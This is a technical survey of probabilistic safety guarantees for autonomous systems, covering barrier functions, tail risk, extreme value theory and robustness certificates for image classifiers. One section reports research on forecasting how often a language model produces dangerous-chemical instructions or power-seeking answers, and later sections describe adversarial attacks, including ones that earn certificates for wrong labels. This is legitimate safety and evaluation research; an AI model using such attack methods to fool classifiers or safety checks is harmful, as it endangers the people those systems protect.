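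In the same example, a Gaussian disturbance with a cutoff of 0.5 m gives a total of 0.06%. For a t disturbance with the same variance, the best cutoff is about 1.5 m and the total is 1.5%. The heavy tail costs a factor of about 25, which is much less than at the car's 5σ bound, but the designer now has to know ζ. Kaypak and colleagues offer the form

ζ(Δ) = A exp(−(Δ/b)^a)

with a = 2 for Gaussian tails and a = 1 for exponential ones. Values of a below 1 describe heavy tails, though not power laws, for which the designer has to supply another ζ. They work out an explicit formula only for Gaussian disturbances.

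A designer can also choose h so that the hard bound always holds. Kaypak and colleagues train a neural network as h, with an output always between −1 and 1, so h can never drop by more than 2, whatever the disturbance. Freedman's inequality then applies, but it is often too loose to be useful. With h₀ = 0.5, κ = 1 and v = 0.05, it limits the probability of failure within 100 steps to 78%, while Ville's inequality limits it to 50%.

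All these bounds concern disturbances to the motion and assume that the controller knows the state. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) adds perception error by splitting the risk into two parts at a threshold η. One part is the probability that the estimated h falls below η. The other is the probability that estimation error makes the true h negative while the estimate still looks safe. A larger η raises the first and lowers the second, so the designer picks the η that minimizes their sum. The second part depends on the tail of the perception error. With η at 1.5 m, summing the per-frame probabilities over 30 frames gives an upper bound on this part of about 0.001% for the car's Gaussian sensor and about 5% for its t sensor.

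Martingale bounds do not require independent disturbances, but their conditions must hold after every possible history. During a run of bad frames, the next error is likely to be large and in the same direction as the last. The expected value of h may then fall faster than the condition allows, unless the controller has detected the run and responded.

### A risk budget for each step

Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, use neither moments nor a hard bound. Their controller chooses actions for which h stays above κ times its current value with probability at least 1 − δ. If

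δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N)

the chance of leaving the safe set within N steps is at most ε. For 10% over 20 steps, δ is about 0.5%. The controller only needs to know how large a disturbance is at that probability, which it can estimate from data without assuming a distribution.

Teuwen and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with an underlying controller that steered it towards a wall. With Gaussian noise of known size and a permitted failure rate of 10% over 20 steps, the robot left the corridor in 3.7% of 5,000 runs when it used their filter. A filter based on Ville's inequality failed in 0.02%, because it kept the robot much further from the walls than necessary. When the permitted rate was 1%, the Ville filter could find no acceptable action, while Teuwen and colleagues' filter failed in 0.46% of runs.

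They also tested the data-driven version with Laplace noise and with t noise of 8 degrees of freedom, and the failure rate stayed below the permitted 10% in both cases. This supports the claim that coverage holds under heavy-tailed noise, but the test was mild. Laplace noise has an exponential tail, which is not strictly heavy, and a t error with 8 degrees of freedom exceeds 5σ about an eighth as often as one with 3 degrees of freedom. A budget of 0.5% per step also does not reach far into the tail.

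Suppose the chance that the car's range error ever exceeds the margin during a one-hour run must be at most 10%. At ten frames a second, this allows about three exceedances per million frames. Counting only estimates that are too long, the required margin is 1.4 m for the Gaussian error and 12.5 m for the t error. For a ten-hour run with the same 10% limit, the margins are 1.5 m and 27 m. The t margin grows with the cube root of the number of frames, while the Gaussian margin hardly changes.

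The formula assumes that disturbances are independent. If errors come in runs, engineers can still add up the per-frame probabilities to get an upper limit on the chance of any failure. For 20 steps, this gives 10.5% instead of the formula's 10%. The sum doesn't limit how long a failure lasts.

### Conditional value at risk

A quantile ignores everything beyond it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. Its formal definition is

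CVaR_ε[L] = min over β of { β + E[max(L − β, 0)]/ε }

where L is the loss and the best β is the quantile that the loss exceeds with probability ε. CVaR is therefore the quantile plus the average overshoot beyond it. At ε = 1%, the size of the car's range error has a CVaR of 0.87 m for the Gaussian and 1.54 m for the t distribution. In the worst 1% of frames, the t error is on average slightly larger than the car's whole margin.

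In *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023), Kishida builds this measure into a barrier condition:

CVaR_ε[−h(next state)] ≤ −κh(current state)

The condition requires h to stay high enough on average across the worst outcomes, which implies that h is high enough with probability at least 1 − ε. It accounts for how bad failures are but does not limit how bad any single failure can be.

Calculating CVaR exactly requires knowing the distribution, and the mean must be finite, which for a power-law tail means an exponent above 1. A CVaR condition also covers only one step. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that ordinary CVaR does not extend naturally to sequential decisions. *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2020) instead nests one CVaR inside another at each step. The result is consistent over time but hard to interpret.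 After two steps at 1%, it concerns the worst 1% of second steps within the worst 1% of first steps, which does not translate into a collision rate.

### Distributionally robust sets

If engineers do not know the distribution, they can ask for safety under every distribution in some set. Kishida uses all distributions with a given mean and covariance and takes the largest CVaR among them. For a zero-mean error in one dimension, the result is

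σ√((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 2.98 m at ε = 1% and 300 m at one in a million. These are almost the same margins as Chebyshev's, and for good reason. When h depends linearly on the disturbance, Kishida points out, the worst-case CVaR condition is equivalent to requiring that h is high enough with probability 1 − ε under every distribution in the set. That is a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality.

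The advantage is that, for flat boundaries, the condition becomes a linear constraint on the control, which a computer can solve quickly. Kishida also combines the condition with a Kalman filter, whose covariance defines the set. That version assumes independent noise with a known, finite covariance, so it does not cover runs of bad frames.

The table gives the margins for a range error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m.

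| Assumption about the error | What the margin covers | Margin at 1% | Margin at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Quantile | 0.77 m | 1.47 m |
| Gaussian | CVaR | 0.87 m | 1.52 m |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Quantile | 1.01 m | 22.5 m |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | CVaR | 1.54 m | 34 m |
| Known variance only | Chebyshev | 3.0 m | 300 m |

Not knowing the error distribution adds about 2 m to the car's safety margin when the allowed failure probability is 1%, but when it is one in a million, the required margin is so large that the car cannot drive. Guarantees that assume only a variance are therefore useful for moderate probabilities, or for systems with plenty of room.

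Another kind of set contains every distribution within a certain distance r of a reference. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share p of the cases by s metres costs at least ps, so

P(|E| > m + s) ≤ P(|reference error| > m) + r/s

To keep the last term at one in a million with s = 1 m, r has to be a millionth of a metre. The car's t error is at least 4.8 cm from the Gaussian by this measure, so a set around the Gaussian large enough to include it would need a margin of about 48 km to keep the term at one in a million. The margin is this large because a small average difference between two distributions allows a very large difference in their tails.

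### Why the guarantees stop at a finite time

The martingale and risk-budget methods give probabilities only for a fixed number of steps. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is unavoidable for a system with independent Gaussian noise added at each step. Suppose the system has to stay within a distance B of some point. A Gaussian disturbance is larger than 2B with some nonzero, though possibly tiny, probability p. A disturbance that large carries the system out, wherever it was. The chance of staying within B for K steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^K, which goes to zero as K grows.

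Cosner and colleagues give an example in which the controller can place the system anywhere before each disturbance. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even from the centre, which is always the best choice, the system has about a 32% chance of leaving the set at each step, so its chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 2%.

A heavy tail makes this failure happen sooner, though it doesn't cause it. If errors are independent, the braking car's sensor error first exceeds 1.5 m after an average of about 48 hours of operation when the errors are Gaussian, and about 31 seconds when they are t-distributed.

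Researchers have overlooked this problem before. A 2021 theorem stated that a system with continuous random noise stays safe for all time with probability one if it satisfies a barrier condition. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved the theorem using Brownian motion on a line, where the safe set is everything from zero upwards. This motion satisfies the condition but has no tendency to stay positive. The original proof covered time with an endless series of intervals, but in this example they all shrink to a single instant. Several later papers had relied on the theorem.

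There are exceptions. So and colleagues prove that a system can stay safe forever if the push away from the edge, relative to the strength of the noise, grows fast enough as the system approaches it. With constant noise, a push proportional to 1/h is enough if the constant of proportionality is large enough, but a push proportional to 1/√h is not, even though it also becomes infinite at the edge. Noise that fades near the edge can have the same effect as a stronger push. A system that keeps moving away from danger can also have a finite total risk. If the risk is 0.1% in the first step and halves with each further step, the total never exceeds 0.2%.

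Only the last of these exceptions helps the car much. Its brakes have a maximum force, its camera delivers a new image only every tenth of a second, and nothing makes its range errors shrink as it nears an obstacle. The risk from one obstacle ends once the car has stopped or driven past it, but the next obstacle brings a new risk.

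## Estimating errors too rare to have been seen

The margins for the braking car depended on how often its sensor makes very large errors. Engineers rarely know this, because their tests may contain no error beyond the bound.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers test n independent cases and see no exceedance. If the true probability of an exceedance is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. They can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. This leaves

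p ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no errors occur in n independent trials, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the rule for any confidence level. At 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2.

With no exceedance in 40,000 cases, the upper limit on the exceedance rate is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. At ten frames a second, that allows 2.7 exceedances an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot show it. A limit of one in a million requires 3 million cases without an exceedance, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ requires 300 million. Sample size constrains conformal prediction in a similar way, since neither method assumes anything about the tail.

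The cases also have to be independent. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken 10 m apart have little in common, so collecting 300 million independent frames would require 3 million km of driving. They also estimate that proving directly that a perception system is safer than German drivers would require people to label 1.5 trillion frames, even under their most favourable assumptions. The labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's GDP in 2019.

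### Predicting human drivers

Cheng and colleagues ran into the same limit in recorded traffic. They studied predictions of where human drivers will go, not perception errors, but a controller treats the two similarly because it plans around a region that it assumes the other car will not leave.

They argue that such a region should fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸, but the lowest failure probability they could find in earlier work on safe planning around people was 0.001. If a region fails with that probability in each ten-second stretch, a car can expect a violation about every three hours.

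Their data came from highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones filmed from above German motorways. Each model received the first two seconds of a ten-second path and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and had to bound the rest of the path. Cheng and colleagues made the task unrealistically easy in three ways:

- Every test situation had close matches in the training data.
- The models knew which lane the driver was heading for.
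- A prediction had to hold for only two seconds, after which the car would plan again.

Even so, the Gaussian models became unreliable below the 1% level, and mixtures of up to four Gaussians were no better there. The Gaussian region for five standard deviations also extended into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard to drive alongside the other car.

Cheng and colleagues then tried a method that assumes no distribution and draws the smallest convex region containing a chosen share of the observed paths. To be reliable at a probability ten times smaller, the method needed ten times as much data. If this trend held down to 10⁻⁸, it would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion km in 2018.

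A third method, scenario optimization, draws a region around all the observed paths and puts an upper bound on the probability that a new path leaves it. With 40,000 paths, the bound was about 10⁻⁴, close to the limit from the rule of three.

The figure of trillions of kilometres is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the data. By the rule of three alone, 300 million ten-second paths at 30 m/s would total only 90 million km. The projection is probably so much larger because each region can use only paths from similar situations, and because placing its edge accurately takes many paths that fall outside it. The proportional relationship is better supported. Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem from learning theory under which the data needed grow at least as fast as 1/p, and the theorem applies as much to perception errors as to drivers.

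### Redundant sensors

For sensing, Cheng and colleagues suggest using several independent modules to get around the data problem. If two modules each fail in one case in 10,000, and they fail independently, both fail together in one case in 100 million. Engineers could then support that joint failure rate with about 37,000 failure-free tests of each module instead of 300 million tests of the pair. Cheng and colleagues think independence may be a fair assumption for sensing, but they do not test it.

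A small departure from independence removes most of the benefit. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if each module fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If each of the two modules fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.01, both fail together about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Ordinary glare could cause this much correlation. Suppose glare affects 1% of frames, and each module fails in 1% of those frames and never otherwise. Even if the modules fail independently in glare, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all frames, or one in a million.

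Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, and statistical tests rejected independence in every case. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Training them to fail on different images could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing them a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, also lowered the correlation, though the errors remained far from independent.

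These networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of images, so their correlations may not apply to a module that fails once in 10,000 cases. Engineers who want to rely on a low correlation still have to prove that it is low. For a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula requires about 270 million joint tests, nearly as many as testing the pair directly would take.

Decades ago, software engineers had several teams write the same program separately, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the finding as robust, with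 replications sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for AI models that write code, where combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independent failures would give. Redundancy is still worth having, but engineers cannot estimate the probability of a joint failure by simply multiplying the individual failure probabilities.

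Different kinds of sensor should make more independent errors than two networks looking at the same image. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, rely on this because testing a whole system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar tends to report objects that are not there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore expect errors of the same type to be approximately independent across sensors.

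This argument covers the physics of sensing but not everything else the sensors share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that can affect camera, lidar and radar alike, such as dirt or condensation on their covers, vibration that shifts them relative to each other, and faulty time stamps. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that sensors are redundant but not independent if the software merges their data into a single picture of the road and needs all of them to do so.

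### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates events rarer than any in the data by assuming that the tail has a regular shape. Averages of many independent values usually approach a Gaussian distribution. The largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, also approaches a standard distribution in most common cases, and there are only three types. A shape parameter ξ (xi) distinguishes them. For errors above a high threshold u, the theory gives

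P(E > u + y | E > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/β).

- **ξ > 0 (Fréchet type):** the tail follows a power law and has no end. The braking car's t-distributed error has ξ = 1/3.
- **ξ = 0 (Gumbel type):** the tail shrinks faster than any power law but still has no end. Gaussian errors belong here, and so do log-normal ones, although they count as heavy-tailed under the definition given earlier.
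- **ξ < 0 (Weibull type):** the tail stops at u + β/|ξ|. A uniform distribution is an example.

A finite worst case therefore exists only if ξ is negative. Suppose that 400 of 40,000 errors are larger than 0.8 m, and that β is 0.15 m. The estimate for an error that only one frame in a million exceeds then depends almost entirely on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Exceeded in one frame per million | Largest possible error |
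|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.4 m | 1.55 m |
| 0 | 2.2 m | None |
| 1/3 | 10 m | None |

The car's 1.5 m margin is enough only in the first row. With 400 errors above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05. If the estimate is zero, the true value could easily be −0.1, which puts the largest possible error at 2.3 m, or 0.1, which allows errors of any size. Even 40,000 measurements might not be enough to determine whether the errors have an upper limit.

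A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer errors to fit it to. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, warn that with little data, there may be no threshold that works well. They consider every tail that keeps falling, or falls along a convex curve, and take the worst one consistent with the data, rather than fitting one formula. Their bounds were correct more often than those from extreme value theory, but also more conservative.

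The measurements suggested that most perception errors are modest and a few are complete failures. If so, the modest errors contain no information about the failures. A sensor with a range of 200 m has a largest possible error, but fitting a curve to errors of one or two metres will not reveal it.

### Assuming that a worst case exists

Some methods assume from the start that ξ is zero or negative. If ξ is negative, they again give a finite error bound, but that bound depends on the assumption as well as the data.

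*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which a system settles back to its resting point. It uses a function V that behaves like stored energy. If V decreases everywhere in a suitable region except at the resting point, the system settles. The method searches the region for places where V decreases most slowly or rises, and records the highest rate of change in each batch of searches. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and calculates the distribution's upper endpoint. The method accepts the region if an upper confidence limit for that endpoint is below zero and the distribution fits the maxima well enough.

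A worst case must exist here because a continuous function on a closed, bounded region has a maximum. Zanotta and colleagues prove that ξ is negative if the maximum is a single regular peak and the searches sample the region in the right proportions. The algorithm reports failure if the fitted ξ is zero or positive. They call the result a conditional certificate because they cannot confirm that a finite search has covered the region well enough.

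On a two-dimensional test system, Zanotta and colleagues' method certified 83% of the true region, while an exact method using the same V certified 95%. In a separate test with a ten-minute limit, their method handled a system with 500 dimensions, while the exact methods handled at most 20. But Zanotta and colleagues had built the 500-dimensional system to be stable, so this test could not show whether their method would catch a violation.

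Their theorem also suggests that in high dimensions, a small error in ξ can greatly change the estimated endpoint. For an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions, ξ is −2/N, which is −0.004 when N is 500. The distance from the centre of the fitted distribution to its endpoint is its scale divided by |ξ|, which here is 250 times the scale. If the fit gave −0.008 instead, that distance would halve. Reducing the standard error of ξ even to 0.004 would take tens of thousands of batches.

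In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) want a classifier that almost never misses a positive case, such as a patient with cancer. Their method clears a patient only if a measurement lies beyond the most extreme value seen in any patient with the disease, plus a margin for more extreme values that have not yet appeared. They assume that ξ is not positive because a heavy tail might need a margin so wide that the classifier could never clear anyone. This is a good practical reason to want a light tail, but it isn't evidence that the data have one.

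The paper acknowledges that its theorem's assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify, and recommends treating the theorem mainly as motivation for the algorithm. The method compared well with established ones on four datasets, and most of its best versions missed at most one positive case per test on average. However, the datasets contained at most about 500 positive cases, which is too few to confirm the miss rate the method aims for, a rate well below one divided by the number of positive cases.

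### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models also need to estimate failures they have not seen, since they may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether extreme value theory can estimate these failures from the smaller test. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model produces a particular undesired output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This is informative even when every actual answer is harmless, because it distinguishes a query with a 1% chance of producing that output from one with a 0.001% chance.

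They converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed the scores have a Gumbel tail (ξ = 0). Under this assumption, the score that one query in n exceeds rises linearly with ln n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger n.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the highest p among 90,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

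Some forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were usually small in absolute terms, and the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02. The forecasts were much closer for multiple-choice questions, where the task was to predict how often a model would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that seeks power. The average error there was 0.06 orders of magnitude.

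This accuracy is useful for deciding where to test further, but much too low for a certificate. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand and drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. They note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

### When many rare situations add up

More data helps engineers estimate a risk but may do little to remove it. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with a self-driving car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

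| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times in testing, and the developers can fix nearly all of them. With 100,000 kinds, testing produces about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them barely lowers the overall rate of surprises. Halving that rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

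Koopman calls this a heavy tail, but here the term refers to the number of different situations, while the heavy tails discussed so far concern the size of an error. The overall rate of surprises is easy to measure, since a thousand in a billion miles give a good estimate, but it is hard to reduce because each fix removes so little of it.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman extends the argument to new combinations of ordinary things. A self-driving car should respond differently to a stop sign held by a construction worker than to one on a fixed post with a pedestrian's hand resting on it. Koopman considers the number of such combinations practically infinite, and adds that retraining may not fix even a known problem. One school district tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, without success.

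The size of the problem is uncertain. The figures in the example are invented, and Koopman's 2018 slide on the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix also covered 49 similar kinds, with no overlap, the same billion miles of testing would remove half the surprises and double the distance between those that remain. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalizing to whole classes of unusual situations will help. The number of surprises also depends on the system, since a situation is not a surprise to a better-trained model that handles it correctly the first time.

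Developers don't have to eliminate every surprise either. Koopman points out that human drivers also meet situations they have never seen, and asks whether developers can catch enough surprises to make the remaining risk acceptable. People often cope by noticing that something is wrong and slowing down before they understand what it is. A car could do the same, but only if it detects that the situation is unfamiliar. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in such situations.

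## Adversarial errors and robustness certificates for classifiers

The methods for estimating rare errors assume that errors occur at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose 3 million independent tests without a failure have shown that a perception module fails on at most one image in a million. That bound holds only for images drawn the way the test images were. An attacker who finds one of the failing images can present it every time, and the module then fails in every attack. For the same reason, engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two sensors to get the probability that both fail if one attacker can target both.

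An attacker can also slightly alter an ordinary image so that the classifier misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such alterations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

Testing a classifier with random noise can miss a weakness that an attacker could exploit, as a simple linear classifier shows. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small labelled photographs, consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of these values and changes its answer when the sum falls by 0.5. The length of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. If a change of length 1 in the most damaging direction lowers the sum by 1, the attacker needs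 a change of length 0.5. A random change has no preferred direction, so its typical effect on the sum is only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of its length. Even a random change ten times as long as the attacker's would alter the answer only about once in 70 million tries.

### The perturbation ball

A worst-case certificate avoids this problem because it covers every error within its bound, however the error arises. For a classifier, the bound usually applies to changes in the input. The perturbation ball around an image x is the set of all images within a distance r of it:

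B_r(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}

A robustness certificate with radius r is a proof that the classifier f gives every image in the ball the same label:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B_r(x)

The distance can be the length used above (the ℓ₂ norm) or the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). A common test radius is 36/255 in the ℓ₂ norm, or about 0.14. Brightness values come in steps of 1/255, so within this radius an attacker can change one value by 36 steps, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one step each.

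A certificate in one norm can give much less protection in another. For example, if an attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.009 to each, or about two steps. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that a certificate can give users a false sense of security when the attacker works in a different norm.

A ball contains too many images to test one by one. Complete verification, which either proves that the label never changes or finds an image where it does, is NP-complete for common neural networks, so it is impractical for large ones. Most methods therefore calculate a radius that is provably safe but may be smaller than the largest safe radius.

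One way is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant L is known. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, the certified ℓ₂ radius is

r = m / (√2 × L)

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, its score vector moves by at most L times the change in the image, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times that movement. With L = 1 and top scores of 2.0 and 1.3, the certified radius is about 0.49. Calculating it takes a single run of the network. For an ordinary network, engineers usually know only a very high upper bound on L, which makes the radius tiny. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend controlling L and encouraging large score differences during training.

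### How randomized smoothing gives a radius

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and does not need its Lipschitz constant. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is more than ½, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within the ℓ₂ radius

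r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so a standard Gaussian variable is below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. A share p of the cloud lies in the region of image space where the original classifier gives the winning label. When an attacker changes the image by δ, the cloud also moves by δ, and the share inside the region may fall.

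Nobody knows the shape of the region, so the proof assumes the worst one. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, the region that loses the most is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this region to contain a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. After the attack, the share inside it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

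This is more than ½ until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which happens when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, let σ be 0.5 and suppose the original classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 1.16. If it labeled only 60% of them "stop sign", the radius would be 0.13. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the copies harder to recognize, which lowers p.

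In practice p has to be estimated by sampling, and the formula uses a lower confidence limit for it. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, take the usual 100,000 samples and allow a 0.1% chance that the limit is above p. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. Doubling that maximum would take more than 500 trillion samples.

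The 0.1% probability comes from noise that the defender draws, so an attacker cannot simply choose to exploit it. The classifier must draw fresh noise for each image, and even then an attacker who can submit thousands of images may get a favorable draw by chance.

This sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time with up to 100,000 samples per image. That is nearly two minutes per image, far too slow for a car that processes ten images a second.

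### The radius as a choice of threat model

The 1.5 m bound for the braking car was meant to describe its sensor's errors, and tests could show it to be wrong. The radius that a classifier has to withstand describes a threat model, the set of changes that designers assume an attacker can make. Researchers usually keep the radius small enough that people would not notice the change, but this does not limit real attackers. Assumption coverage is also hard to define here, because test data cannot show how often an attacker will stay within the radius.

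Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report the objection that the ℓp threat model is too weak because real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. They also report the objection that it is too strong because it assumes attackers control every pixel, which someone tampering with a road sign does not.

Physical changes are usually far outside the ball. Certified radii for ImageNet are mostly around 1 or less. Classifiers commonly process ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 brightness values, so raising every value by a single step of 1/255 is a change of length 1.5. A patch that covers 1% of the image and changes the values under it by 0.5 is a change of length about 19. Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks that have worked, including patches that made vehicles read stop signs as speed limits, and eyeglasses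 that fooled face recognition. The certificate gives no protection against changes outside the ball, though such changes don't necessarily fool the classifier, and one extra step of brightness almost never would.

### What a radius tells a user

Suppose a classifier labels an image "speed limit 80" with a certified radius of 0.5. Every image within 0.5 of this one then gets the same label. If an attacker altered the image by no more than 0.5, the unaltered original is one of those images, so the attack did not change the label.

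A certified label can still be wrong, because the classifier may have misclassified the original image or the attacker may have changed it by more than 0.5. A classifier that gives every image the same label would always receive the largest possible certificate. Cullen and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a certificate does not show whether an image has been attacked.

This is consistent with Mangal and colleagues' theorem that a certified input "is not an adversarial example", because the theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the radius. Its proof shows only that the received image and the original get the same label.

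Wrong predictions often receive certificates even without an attacker. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applied randomized smoothing to a large image model and counted how many ImageNet images received a certificate and how many of those the model classified correctly. The last column follows from the paper's figures.

| Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
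|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

Labels with larger radii were right more often, so the radius is some evidence of correctness. But even at a radius of 0.75, about one in five certified labels was wrong.

The third column gives certified accuracy, the usual measure of progress. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker limited to the radius can push a classifier's accuracy below this figure. Their proof assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as the test images, and that images with different true labels are at least two radii apart. Under these assumptions, the 55.2% is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, up to sampling error, for the whole collection and not for any one image.

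Methods that certify with a single run of the network have lower certified accuracy than randomized smoothing. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant and up to 2 billion parameters. The largest has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, compared with 35.0% for a similar kind of network from 2023. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was still improving as their networks grew. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% at a radius of 0.14 for a much smaller network with randomized smoothing, but this took 2,000 runs per image and the certificates have a small chance of being false.

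A deployed system can use certificates by rejecting every image that does not receive one. But an attacker who cannot change an image's label may still be able to make the system reject the image. Repeated rejections could make a self-driving car brake for no reason.

### Certified mistakes made on purpose

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. They changed images by much more than the certified radius but kept them looking natural to people. The altered images were far enough from the boundary between labels that the classifier certified the wrong labels. The attack worked on every validation image they tried for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer.

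On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii on average than the unaltered images at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. A user who took a large radius as a reason to trust a label would have trusted the altered images more. On ImageNet, the altered images had a larger average radius only at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30). At the two higher levels, their radii were clearly smaller.

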